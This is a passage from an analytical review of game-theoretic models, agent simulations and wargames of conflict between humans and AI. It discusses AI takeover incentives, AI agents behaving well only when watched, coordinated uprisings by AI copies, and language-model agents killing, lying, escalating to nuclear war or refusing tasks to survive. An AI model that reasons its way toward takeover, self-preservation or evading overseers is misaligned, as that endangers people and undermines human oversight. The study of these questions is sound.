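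Trade could also make the AI stronger. If an AI with half of humans' resources earned enough to match them, its chance of winning would rise from 33% to 50% at *k* = 1, and from 6% to 50% at *k* = 4. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI rights could do harm this way, by postponing a war until humans had no hope of winning it. They would restrict self-improvement and forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence. They would base fines on how much power an AI stood to gain from breaking these rules, since a breach might not cause any immediate harm, but the fines would work only while courts could still collect them.

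### Gans's self-restraining AI

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018; journal version 2026) examines whether an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would take over the world's resources. Its model is a "jungle economy" with no trade, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without losing anything. The slightest advantage is decisive, as in a contest with a very large *k*. An AI that is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources therefore takes everything.

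Gans then supposes that the AI starts with no power and must use resources to gain it. The AI keeps gaining power as long as the next person has more resources than the AI must use to gain power over them. For example, suppose people own 100 units in total, spread evenly. If gaining power over a fraction *y* of them uses 60*y*² units, the AI stops after taking resources from 83% of people. If it uses 40*y*² units, the AI takes resources from everyone.

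The main result also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AI systems with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a system that specialises in it. Such a system would have its own goal and would become stronger than the paperclip AI, so it could take the paperclip AI's resources too. A paperclip AI clever enough to foresee this never switches the system on, because it faces the same control problem that people face when they build an AI.

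The result no longer holds if the AI can increase its own power directly. It also fails if the AI can build a specialist that reliably shares its goal, because the AI would then lose nothing by letting the specialist take control. An AI might do this by copying itself, although a copy that then improved itself might not keep the original goal. The model also does not account for people building the power-seeking system themselves, which Gans calls the greater risk in VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*. The model therefore identifies one reason for restraint, which applies only to an AI that cannot solve its own alignment problem.

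### Growth in exchange for a risk of extinction

Growiec and Prettner do not model a fight. They expect AI to take control partly because companies that let it make decisions will outcompete those that don't. If so, peaceful commerce could transfer power to AI. The transfer would be permanent, and people would survive only if the AI's goals suited them.

The paper then examines how much risk of extinction a planner acting for humanity should accept in return for faster growth. In its main example, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and by 30% a year if an aligned AI takes over. If a misaligned AI takes over, it kills everyone at once. The planner discounts the future by 3% a year.

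The answer depends mostly on how much people benefit from becoming very rich, which the model represents with a risk-aversion parameter, *θ*. If *θ* is above 1, the benefit of extra consumption approaches a ceiling, so even enormous wealth cannot justify much risk. There is no ceiling if *θ* is 1 or less. The planner accepts a risk of up to 45% when *θ* is 1, but only up to 0.28% when it is 1.5, the value Growiec and Prettner prefer. (One passage of the April 2026 revision gives 0.0028%, but the paper's table and a recalculation both give 0.28%.)

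These limits also depend on an assumption the paper discusses much less, that death is equivalent to living at a minimum level of consumption. The model's results can be reproduced if today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which looks like a yearly income of about $47,000 compared with a minimum of $1. The third column below recalculates the limits with today's consumption at 50 times the minimum.

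| *θ* | Highest acceptable risk in the paper | Highest acceptable risk if consumption is 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

A more realistic minimum therefore makes the acceptable risk about 30 times higher at the paper's preferred value. It has much less effect on how much consumption the planner would give up to avoid extinction. With *θ* at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, or about 75% with the higher minimum. So the case for spending far more on AI safety is stronger than the case for any particular limit on risk. These results can't be used to estimate how likely a takeover is, because the model takes that probability as an input.

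## What have rule-based simulations of human and AI agents found?

Rule-based simulations have produced little evidence about whether humans and AI would fight. Hardly any include both, and those that do mostly study cooperation. The best-known simulation of violent unrest has no AI in it, but it is relevant because, unlike most of the models so far, it doesn't treat each side as a single player. It shows how violence can spread through a crowd in which almost nobody would start it.

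### Epstein's model of rebellion

In *Modeling civil violence*, Epstein (2002) simulated people who live on a 40-by-40 grid and can rebel against a central authority. One setting starts with about 1,120 people and 64 police agents. The program picks people and police one at a time, in random order, and moves each to a random square within its range of vision. After moving, a police agent arrests a random rebel it can see, and a person decides whether to rebel.

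A person's grievance is *H*(1 − *L*), where *H* is the person's hardship and *L* is the government's legitimacy. Both are between 0 and 1. Hardship varies randomly from person to person, while legitimacy is the same for everyone. The person estimates the chance of arrest as 1 − e^(−2.3*C*/*A*), where *C* is the number of police agents in view and *A* is the number of rebels in view, including the person deciding. The expected risk is this chance times the person's risk aversion, another random number between 0 and 1. The person rebels if grievance exceeds the expected risk by more than 0.1.

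For example, a person with a hardship of 0.8 and a risk aversion of 0.5, under a government with a legitimacy of 0.4, has a grievance of 0.48. With one police agent in view for each rebel, the chance of arrest is 0.90 and the risk is 0.45. Grievance exceeds risk by only 0.03, so the person stays quiet. With half as many police agents, the chance of arrest falls to 0.68 and the risk to 0.34. Grievance then exceeds risk by 0.14, and the person rebels.

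### How a rebellion spreads

Each new rebel lowers the chance of arrest for the next one. Suppose six people can all see each other and have the same hardship and government as in the last example, but differ in risk aversion. The table shows how many rebels each person must count, including themselves, before joining in.

| Risk aversion | Rebels needed with one police agent in view | Rebels needed with two |
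|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 |

With one police agent, the first person rebels alone, which is enough for the second to join, then the third, until all six have rebelled, assuming the police agent arrests nobody in the meantime. With two police agents, nobody rebels. If the first person were missing, the other five wouldn't rebel even with one police agent, though their own attitudes would be the same.

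In the full simulation, rebels sometimes gather by chance where there are few police, and others nearby join them. Epstein ran the simulation for 100,000 steps and counted an outburst whenever more than 50 people were rebelling. The gaps between outbursts averaged 60 steps but varied widely.

### Which results required a simulation?

Some of Epstein's results follow from the rules and need no simulation. In a second version of the model, which has two ethnic groups, "rebelling" means killing a member of the other group, and legitimacy represents how far each group accepts the other's right to exist. When Epstein set legitimacy to 0.9, the groups lived together peacefully without police. The rules guaranteed this result, because at 0.9 nobody's grievance can be more than 0.1, and a person becomes violent only if it is.

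At 0.8, with no police, everyone with a hardship above 0.5 is violent, which is about half the starting population. One group exterminated the other in all 30 runs. Widespread killing is easy to predict from the rules, but extermination in every run is harder to predict.

Epstein also varied the share of squares with police from 0 to 10%, running the model 50 times at each level. More police delayed extermination on average but made its timing less predictable. When police held at least 8% of the squares, some runs ended within tens of cycles, while others were still going at 15,000 cycles, when Epstein stopped them. Because of this cutoff, the averages for large police forces are probably too low.

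In the rebellion version, how quickly legitimacy fell mattered more than how far. It could fall gradually from 0.9 to 0.2 without an uprising, but a sudden drop from 0.9 to 0.7 caused one. In the gradual case, police arrested the angriest people one by one, before others could join them. This result probably depends on the jail terms, which Epstein made infinite in these runs, so nobody arrested came back. When police numbers were cut gradually, however, one more small cut eventually set off a large rebellion.

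### What if the rebels were AI systems?

Epstein's article does not discuss AI, but someone could adapt the model by treating AI systems as the population and human overseers as the police. Hardship might represent how much human control interferes with an AI's goals. Epstein was surprised to find that angry people stayed quiet near police and rebelled once the police moved away. AI systems that followed the same rule would behave well only while overseers were watching.

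Other features of the model fit AI less well. Its outbursts depend on people seeing only what is near them. With legitimacy at 0.82, about 500 of the 1,120 people would rebel if there were no police. With 64 police agents and everyone able to see the whole grid, only about 20 of them would rebel, because the others would see roughly three police agents for every rebel. AI systems that shared information might have fewer accidental uprisings than the people in Epstein's model.

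Uprisings in the model also need a few people who are angrier or bolder than the rest, but copies of one AI might all be alike. Suppose 1,000 copies have the grievance and risk aversion from the first example, and all are in view of 100 police agents. The first copy to rebel would face all 100 alone, so none would start. Yet if all 1,000 rebelled together, the chance of arrest would be only about 21%, and every copy would prefer to continue. The copies are in a stag hunt, so the outcome depends on whether they can coordinate. Epstein's rule can't represent this coordination because each agent reacts only to rebels it can already see.

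### "Do AI agents trump human agency?"

*Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Monasterio Astobiza, 2025) simulates a society of artificial agents in NetLogo, a program for building such models. The society has four types of agent: cooperators hold the group together, defectors pursue their own gain, super-reciprocators amplify cooperation, and free riders exploit the efforts of others. Monasterio Astobiza varied conditions such as crowding, resources and the network connecting the agents, and tracked 12 measures of the agents' behavior.

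The size of the simulation is unclear. The abstract reports 157,097 iterations, but the author's post about the work, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, describes a population of 157,000 agents. An iteration is normally one pass through the program's rules, not an agent. The abstract's more exact figure is probably the right one. Neither source gives the number of separate runs, which readers would need to judge how much the results vary by chance.

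Agents reached a strong consensus when the population density was below 0.4, and broke into competing groups when it was above 0.8. Cooperation lasted only when a resource setting was at least 6. These thresholds came from running the model, but cooperators and free riders were built into it. The thresholds are in the model's own units, so a resource setting of 6 does not correspond to any known amount of energy or money.

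According to the post, the agents were not programmed to value conformity but moved towards it under stress. The evidence for this is hard to interpret because "alignment", here meaning how closely the agents' behaviour converged, changed little between conditions. It stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 in all of them, including those the abstract describes as strong consensus and as fragmentation.

The simulation cannot answer the question in its title, because none of its four types of agent represents a human. The post argues that people have less room for their own judgement as AI systems become better coordinated, but it supports this with an analogy to software that screens job applicants. To test the claim, the modeller would have to add human agents and define loss of agency, for example as people's choices no longer affecting the outcome. In *Agency in the Age of AI*, Swarup (2025) argues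 that researchers need a better theory of agency, and better ways to use it in agent-based models, to study how AI harms or benefits people.

### Mixed populations of humans and AI

Evolutionary game models put humans and AI in the same population. People in these models play a simple game and tend to copy strategies that earn more, while the AI agents usually keep one strategy. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan -- which AI is needed for humanity?* (2023), humans and AI agents play a prisoner's dilemma, either with anyone in the population or only with their neighbours in a network. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (2024) also uses a prisoner's dilemma, but people can cooperate partially or with some probability.

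*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) simulates a game in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. "Samaritan" AI agents always make a generous offer when proposing and insist on one when receiving. People can copy other people or the AI agents.

AI agents that always help can increase cooperation among people, but the size of the effect depends on how strongly people respond to payoffs. Suppose 1,000 people and 100 such agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which players who help earn 1 less than players who don't. Each person occasionally compares payoffs with a random person or AI agent, and copies that player with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*sD*)), where *D* is how much more the other player earned and *s* is the strength of people's response. Ignoring random fluctuations, the share of people who help settles at 0.1/(e^*s*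 − 1), which is about 95% if *s* is 0.1 but only 6% if *s* is 1. Anyone using this model to make a forecast would need to know how readily people imitate AI.

The most hostile move in these prisoner's dilemmas is refusing to help, so no player can injure or remove another. An AI agent with a fixed strategy also can't react to threats or wait for a better moment to attack, though many of the earlier models treat both behaviors as central.

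### Predators, prey and contests of endurance

*A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) comes closer to conflict, but all its agents are artificial. The predators learn by trial and error to hunt simulated prey, and the numbers of both rise and fall in cycles. The cycles resemble those of the Lotka–Volterra equations from biology. If *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators, the equations are

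d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *bxy* and d*y*/d*t* = *cxy* − *dy*.

Prey multiply at rate *a* until predators catch them, and predators multiply by catching prey but die off at rate *d* without them. The researchers found that the regular cycles depended on the predators' ability to learn. They also added a new kind of prey to check whether the pattern was specific to the original setup.

Applying these equations to humans and AI requires deciding which side depends on the other. If AI were the predator, it would die out soon after humans did. That might be true of an AI that needed people to maintain its hardware, but not of one that could run its own power stations and factories.

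*Serious Games* (2025), a review of games between humans and AI, suggests studying competition for resources as a war of attrition. In this game, two sides compete for a prize, and both lose more the longer they hold out. Suppose the prize is worth 10 days of losses to humans and 100 days of losses to an AI. In the equilibrium where each side gives up at random, each must give up at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between holding out and giving up. That rate is 10% a day for the AI and 1% a day for humans. The AI therefore gives up first about 91% of the time, although it values the prize far more relative to its daily losses. In other equilibria, one side gives up immediately, so the game alone does not predict who would win.

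The table below lists the simulations in this section. In none of them do humans and AI use violence against each other.

| Simulation | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein | People and police | Rebel, kill and make arrests |
| Monasterio Astobiza | Four types of artificial agent | Cooperate or compete |
| *Discriminatory or Samaritan* | Humans and AI agents | Help or refuse to help |
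| *Cooperative bots* | Humans and simple bots | Help fully, partly or not at all |
| *Evolution of fairness* | Humans and AI agents | Divide a resource |
| *AI Population Dynamics* | AI predators and simulated prey | Hunt and reproduce |

### Can other researchers check the results?

Small details of a program can decide its results. NetLogo's *Rebellion*, a version of Epstein's model, did not produce long calm periods broken by sudden outbursts until its builders rounded the ratio of police to rebels down to a whole number. With this change, the chance of arrest is zero whenever rebels outnumber the police in view.

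The rounding makes a large difference to cautious people. Suppose someone has the same grievance as before, 0.48, but a risk aversion of 0.9, and sees one police agent for every two rebels. Under Epstein's published formula, the risk is 0.62 and the person stays quiet, but with rounding the risk is zero and the person rebels. Rounding doesn't appear in Epstein's article, so either the original program included it or the two versions differ in some other way.

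Reporting standards are meant to prevent this kind of confusion. A common one, ODD ("overview, design concepts and details"), requires modellers to describe the agents, the order in which they act, their starting values and all their rules, so that someone else could rebuild the model.

Published code makes these simulations easier to check. Epstein's rebellion model is available in NetLogo and in Python, as Mesa's *Epstein Civil Violence Model*. An online catalogue of models has no code for a later study of civil violence, *Model reduction for agent-based social simulation* by Kevrekidis, Zou and colleagues (2012). *Coherence vs Entrainment in Human-AI Agentic Systems* (2026) comes with its code, analysis scripts and data from 1,500 runs, which varied the share of AI agents and exposed the system to repeated stress. It studies the ability of coordinated systems to withstand disruption, not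 whether their members fight.

Other people can repeat a simulation's result by running its code, but this does not show that the inputs are realistic. Epstein did not try to measure hardship or legitimacy, because he first wanted to see whether simple rules could produce recognisable unrest. A version with AI systems would need evidence about how strongly they object to human control and how much risk they would accept to escape it.

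## What happens when language models or human experts play the sides?

Some language models attack readily in simulated conflicts and others never do, and a small change in the instructions can change a model's behavior. When American officials and analysts played out a crisis with a rogue AI, every group wanted to shut down vulnerable systems and strike back. These studies record choices that the earlier conflict models had to assume. But in none of them do humans and an AI both decide how to act against each other, so each study provides evidence about one side at most.

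### What replaces the rules

In a simulation run on language models, a language model chooses each agent's moves, whereas Epstein's model of rebellion uses a formula. Each turn, the program sends the language model a prompt describing the agent's situation and possible moves. The model replies with a move and usually some reasoning, and the program carries out the move and writes the next prompt. The reply is usually partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different moves.

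The model's tendencies come from the text it learned from and its developer's later training, and the people running the simulation control neither. For example, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, suspects that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 avoided escalation in some games because people had rated its answers during training, but notes that nobody outside the company can prove this.

The payoffs are missing too. A researcher can try to infer them from an agent's choices, but this works only if the choices stay the same when the prompt describes the same situation in different words. An agent whose choices change with the wording doesn't have fixed payoffs, so a payoff table can't describe it.

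### Two agents with nothing to eat

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* includes a similar test. Two agents stand next to each other on a grid without food, each with 20 units of energy. Standing still uses 1 unit per step, moving uses 2, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. An agent can share its energy, or kill the other agent and take what it has. An agent that immediately kills the other and then stands still would live about twice as long as it otherwise could.

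The standard prompt explains these rules without giving the agents a goal. A second version adds the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, with the added sentence | Shared energy, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
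| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All of these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each figure, although the researchers do not give the number. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and in one of six with the added sentence. If the sentence had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. The zeros are also uncertain, because a model that attacks 39% of the time has a 5% chance of not attacking in any of six trials.

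The researchers suggest that GPT-4o has a genuine survival instinct, because it mostly stopped attacking when a sentence added to the prompt described a game. But the standard prompt resembles stories in which desperate characters kill to stay alive, and the model may have been continuing such a story. The added sentence changes none of the rules, so if its effect is real, no single payoff table fits GPT-4o's behaviour, unless the model took the sentence to mean that death in the game did not matter. Other wording seems to have mattered less. In preliminary tests, the agents behaved much the same when the researchers replaced "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate".

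A second experiment is closer to the shutdown models, because the agent must choose between its task and its survival. The researchers told each agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. In one version, the agent had to cross a poisoned area, and the prompt said that entering it would soon kill the agent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro entered the poisoned area every time. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4o mini also obeyed a third of the time on the poisoned route, but this is weaker evidence of self-preservation because it obeyed only half the time on the safe one.

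Refusing does not prove that a model values its own survival. An agent might take the warning as advice not to go, or expect to die before reaching the treasure. The researchers also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their results are mixed. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models, did not attack in the two-agent trials or refuse to cross the poison.

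### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put language models together in simulated worlds for much longer. The researchers work for Emergence AI, the start-up that built the platform. Each of the five worlds began with ten agents in different roles, such as explorer or conflict mediator. The agents could visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools, which let them vote, write, steal, punch and burn down buildings. They needed energy to survive and credits to recharge it. Four worlds each ran on a single language model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Each run was meant to last 15 days.

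In the next table, the crime totals for the single-model worlds come from Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. The other figures come from Akkil and colleagues.

| World | Crimes | Agents alive after 15 days | Lies confirmed from records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
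| Mixed | 237 | 3 | 12 |

The Grok world attracted the most attention because its agents all died within four days. But crime does not explain survival in these worlds. The Gemini world had no deaths despite far more crimes in total, averaging about 46 a day over 15 days, which was about the same daily rate as in the Grok world. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes and died within about a week because, according to Angelo, they forgot to look after themselves.

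In Emergence World, an agent dies only if it runs out of energy or the others vote to remove it, so the Grok agents did not fight to the last survivor. Violence and theft may still have contributed to the deaths, since an agent without credits cannot recharge.

The prompt also encouraged some of the crime. Agents have a need for "influence", and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it. The prompt also states that physical violence is criminal. It includes instructions for stealing credits and a warning that stealing is illegal. The crime totals therefore partly measure how each model handles conflicting instructions.

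Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends on the agents around it. In the all-Grok world, 4.6% of the agents' actions were crimes. At that rate, the three Grok agents in the mixed world, where agents ran on different models, would have committed about 105 crimes in their 2,277 actions, but they committed 10. Claude agents committed no crimes in the all-Claude world, but the two in the mixed world committed three crimes in 8,168 actions.

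The drop for Grok is large, but individual agents also varied a great deal. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 crimes. The third committed only three, even though it was the conflict mediator, instructed in its role description to create conflict, including through physical confrontation. Because agents running on the same model differed this much, comparing averages from single runs could easily mislead.

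Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have come to a natural end or that the agents began to restrain one another. A simpler possible explanation is that seven of the ten agents died, perhaps including the two main offenders.

Some of the lies resemble the bluffing in the bargaining models. In most of the lies in the Claude world, an agent claimed to have no credits left and asked others for help, although the records showed it had some. Akkil and colleagues used another language model to search for lies, then checked its findings against the records. It flagged 28 statements in the mixed world, of which the researchers could confirm only 12. Some of the other 16 were true reports of theft or arson. Relying on the language model alone would have greatly overstated the amount of deception.

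Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times but report only one "representative" run. They say the general pattern held each time while the numbers varied, but not how many runs there were or how much the numbers varied. Readers therefore cannot tell whether three survivors in the mixed world is a typical result or one of many different outcomes. The researchers also used cheaper models instead of each company's best, and they warn against treating the results as a ranking.

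These simulations can show that groups of AI agents with the same rules may end up in very different states, which is a problem for models that treat all AI systems as one player. None of the simulated worlds included humans, so the simulations don't provide an estimate of how often such agents would attack people.

### Language models as heads of state

In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) used language models to play countries. They gave each agent a profile of its country's leadership, military strength, resources, history, policies and public mood. They wanted to find out whether the agents would repeat the decisions that led to the two world wars and the wars of China's Warring States period, and whether different conditions could have prevented those wars.

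Reproducing history is a weak test of a language model because the model was probably trained on many accounts of how these wars began. Removing the countries' names might not strengthen the test if the profiles were detailed enough to identify them.

Payne's nuclear crisis games avoid this problem by using invented states, though they loosely resemble the two sides in the Cold War. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns. In each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible knew it was accidental.

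At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached threats to use strategic ones. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. When one side made a nuclear threat or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. This resembles the last-round problem in repeated trade, where a side has less reason for restraint when no future trade is at stake. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

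The opponents in the deadline games had learned to expect restraint. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for most of 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th, just before the deadline. An AI that behaves well while it has time may behave differently when it is about to lose, as the shutdown models also suggest. But GPT-5.2 was playing a national leader, not defending itself against people who wanted to switch it off.

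Payne says that GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and that in two games accidents escalated its lesser attacks to that level. But according to several footnotes, the model chose all-out war itself. This matters because Payne cites the two games as evidence that training leaves some limits in place even under extreme pressure.

Each model also played one game against itself. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations. Each result comes from a single game, but they suggest that changing the player can matter as much as changing the rules.

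### How the scenario shapes the answer

Payne reports strong support for several theories of war between states. One is that a side may attack because it expects its position to weaken, as in the bargaining model. The language models reasoned this way in every game designed to test this theory. However, the scenario instructions included a warning that their opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited it when explaining its choices. The games show that a model can apply the logic of preventive war when a prompt describes the conditions for it, but they are much weaker evidence that a model would notice those conditions for itself.

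The same problem affects Payne's description of Gemini as a "madman" that used its unpredictability as a weapon. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini may have been following the briefing, at least when it played that leader.

Payne did not give the models explicit payoffs and assumed that they would try to make their state secure. But every game had a winner, and a nuclear strike could bring outright victory. A real nuclear war would be closer to chicken, because both sides might lose almost everything. A model playing to win Payne's game would have had good reason to escalate, even if it could predict how terrible a real nuclear war would be.

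### Would people have made the same choices?

Payne's study had no human players, so the 95% figure is hard to interpret. No state has used nuclear weapons since 1945, but people may also use them more freely in a game, where nobody dies, than real leaders would. The most informative comparison would be with human experts playing the same scenarios.

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. According to Payne, they found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that the models' choices depended strongly on how the scenario was presented. The models also failed to respond realistically to differences between opponents. Payne adds that Rivera and colleagues found in the same year that several language models tended to escalate in simpler conflict scenarios.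 Both studies used models that are now at least two years old.

Even a moderate difference in how language models and people play could reverse a prediction. In the first stag hunt described above, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose people would attack 20% of the time, but a language model playing their side attacks 60% of the time. An AI would then do best to hold back against the people but attack the language model. A researcher who used the language model in place of people could therefore predict a war that the people would have avoided.

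Language models may be better suited to playing the AI side, since they are AI systems themselves. But a model may behave differently in a role than it would on its own behalf, as GPT-4o's response to one sentence about a game suggests. Later models may also not resemble current ones, since the models in these studies differed greatly from one another even though companies released them within about two years.

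### Officials and analysts against a rogue AI

Exercises with human players can help show how people would respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran from spring 2025. About 50 people played members of a National Security Council committee advising the president. Seventeen of the players were current or former US government officials, and most of the others were analysts.

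Each two-hour exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

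In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading, but they could not easily do both. The two-player models leave out this problem because each side knows who its opponent is. In a real crisis, an AI that could disguise the source of an attack might cause a war between its human opponents.

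Players in all four exercises wanted to shut down infected machines and isolate critical infrastructure from attack. They doubted the government could do this, because it did not know exactly which systems were at risk and would need help from the companies that made or ran them. Once they knew a rogue AI was responsible, every group also wanted to attack it. They were unsure how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics.

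These choices do not show whether humans and AI would be playing a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because attacking is the best reply to an attack in both games, and the AI had already killed people and was still expanding. The exercises would distinguish the games better if the players had met a misaligned AI that had not yet harmed anyone, because they could then have chosen whether to strike first.

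The players also had little chance to bargain. They wanted to know more about the AI's motives so that they could communicate with it, but the scenario included no reply from the AI. The report does not mention any group offering the AI a settlement. The designers had decided in advance that the players would lack the information that makes bargaining easier.

The designers also decided what the AI would do instead of having someone play it. The AI could not adapt to a shutdown, hide its strength or accept terms, so the exercises cannot show whether the players' plans would have worked. They also cannot show how likely such a crisis is, because the designers put every group in one.

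Smith and colleagues make the more modest claim that games are useful for exploring a problem when researchers do not yet know which factors matter or how they are related. They used the exercises to list questions that officials would need to answer, as well as capabilities and plans that might help, such as faster ways to trace an attack, backup systems for essential services and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. They say that judging which policies are best would require more runs.

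Chance could have had a large effect on the results, because there were only four exercises and the mix of players varied. Nine of the 12 players in the third exercise were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth were current or former officials. The organisers also changed the scenario slightly between runs. Agreement across all four groups is therefore more informative than any one group's choices, although it may partly reflect that every group had the same briefing and was advising the same government.

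RAND plans to repeat the scenario with changes, such as giving players a quick way to trace the attack or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing the runs would show which information or defences change players' decisions. If a separate team or a language model played the AI, researchers could also study threats, bluffs and offers. The results would still depend on the goals the organisers gave the AI player.

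## Which assumptions decide whether a model predicts conflict?

In most of these models, the prediction depends on whether either side would gain more from a successful attack than from lasting peace. Their predictions differ because they make different assumptions about how likely an attack is to succeed, how much the winner values the future, and whether the AI still needs people. Most also represent humanity and AI as one player each. Dropping that assumption can make conflict more or less likely, depending mainly on who allies with whom.

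### Changing one input at a time

In the simplest kind of sensitivity analysis, the modeler changes one input, keeps the others at their starting values and checks whether the result changes. This method can miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

Suppose, for example, that the AI in Saklakov's takeover model incurs a penalty of ten times its reward per step if it takes over. The table shows how much more the AI would get from taking over than from cooperating, so it cooperates when the number is negative.

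| | 0.1% risk of shutdown per step | 1% risk of shutdown per step |
|---|---|---|
| **Discount factor 0.9** | −10.9 | −10.2 |
| **Discount factor 0.99** | −2.0 | +38.7 |

In the top-left cell, the AI cooperates, and it still does if only its patience or only the risk of shutdown increases. Someone who tested each input separately would conclude that neither changes the prediction. But if both increase, the AI does much better by taking over, because it now cares about the future and expects to be shut down.

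### Changing many inputs together

Variance-based methods avoid this problem by varying all the inputs at once. The analyst chooses a range for each input, runs the model many times with random values from those ranges, and measures how widely the results spread. The method then divides that spread, or variance, among the inputs and their interactions into shares called Sobol indices.

If the four cells in the table are equally likely, patience alone accounts for 50% of the variance and shutdown risk alone for 26%. Their interaction accounts for the other 24%. An input's "total" index includes its interactions, so that index is 74% for patience and 50% for shutdown risk.

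These shares depend on what the analyst measures and on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If the output is only whether the AI takes over, then patience, shutdown risk and their interaction each account for a third. If the higher risk of shutdown is 10% instead of 1%, the share for patience alone falls from 50% to 40%. Without evidence for the ranges, an analyst can learn how the model behaves, but not which input matters most in reality.

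### Changing the model's structure

Some assumptions are part of a model's rules, so changing its inputs does not test them. For example, no set of inputs to Saklakov's formula for the AI's incentive can show what would happen if people chose when to use the off switch. Testing that requires a model with different rules, and changing the rules can reverse the effect of an input.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Saklakov about patience. Thompson's AI is too strong for people to punish or escape, and it gives no weight to their welfare. It can steal everything they have, after which they will produce less, or it can "tax" them by taking only part of their output so that they keep working.

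Suppose taxing people yields the AI 6 in every period, while stealing from them yields 10 in the first period and 2 in each later one. The AI taxes people if its discount factor is at least 0.5, so a more patient AI is safer for people in Thompson's model. Thompson warns that building AI systems with short-term goals could backfire. In Saklakov's model, a more patient AI is more dangerous, and short-term goals would reduce the incentive to take over.

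The two models differ in where the AI's future income comes from. People produce it in Thompson's model, while in Saklakov's the AI earns the same reward with or without them. Thompson argues that people would stay useful because of comparative advantage, but the AI in the model has no option to replace them with machines. If it had that option, greater patience might protect people only up to a point. Suppose the AI would lose a net 20 in the first period by replacing people, then get 7 in every later period. It would steal if its discount factor were below 0.5, tax if it were between 0.5 and about 0.96, and replace people if it were higher.

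Changing the rule by which players choose can also reverse a result. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* criticises one-turn games as too simple and discusses the Berge equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for the other. Under this rule, the players in a prisoner's dilemma avoid conflict even though their payoffs are unchanged. But the paper argues that current AI development does not meet the conditions for such cooperation. For example, even developers can't see what an AI system values, and the system has no reason to believe that people are trying to maximise its welfare.

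### How many games are possible?

A symmetric game with two moves has four payoffs, which a player can rank in 24 ways if there are no ties. In 12 of these rankings, the player prefers peace to mutual attack. Among those 12, two more comparisons determine the type of game.

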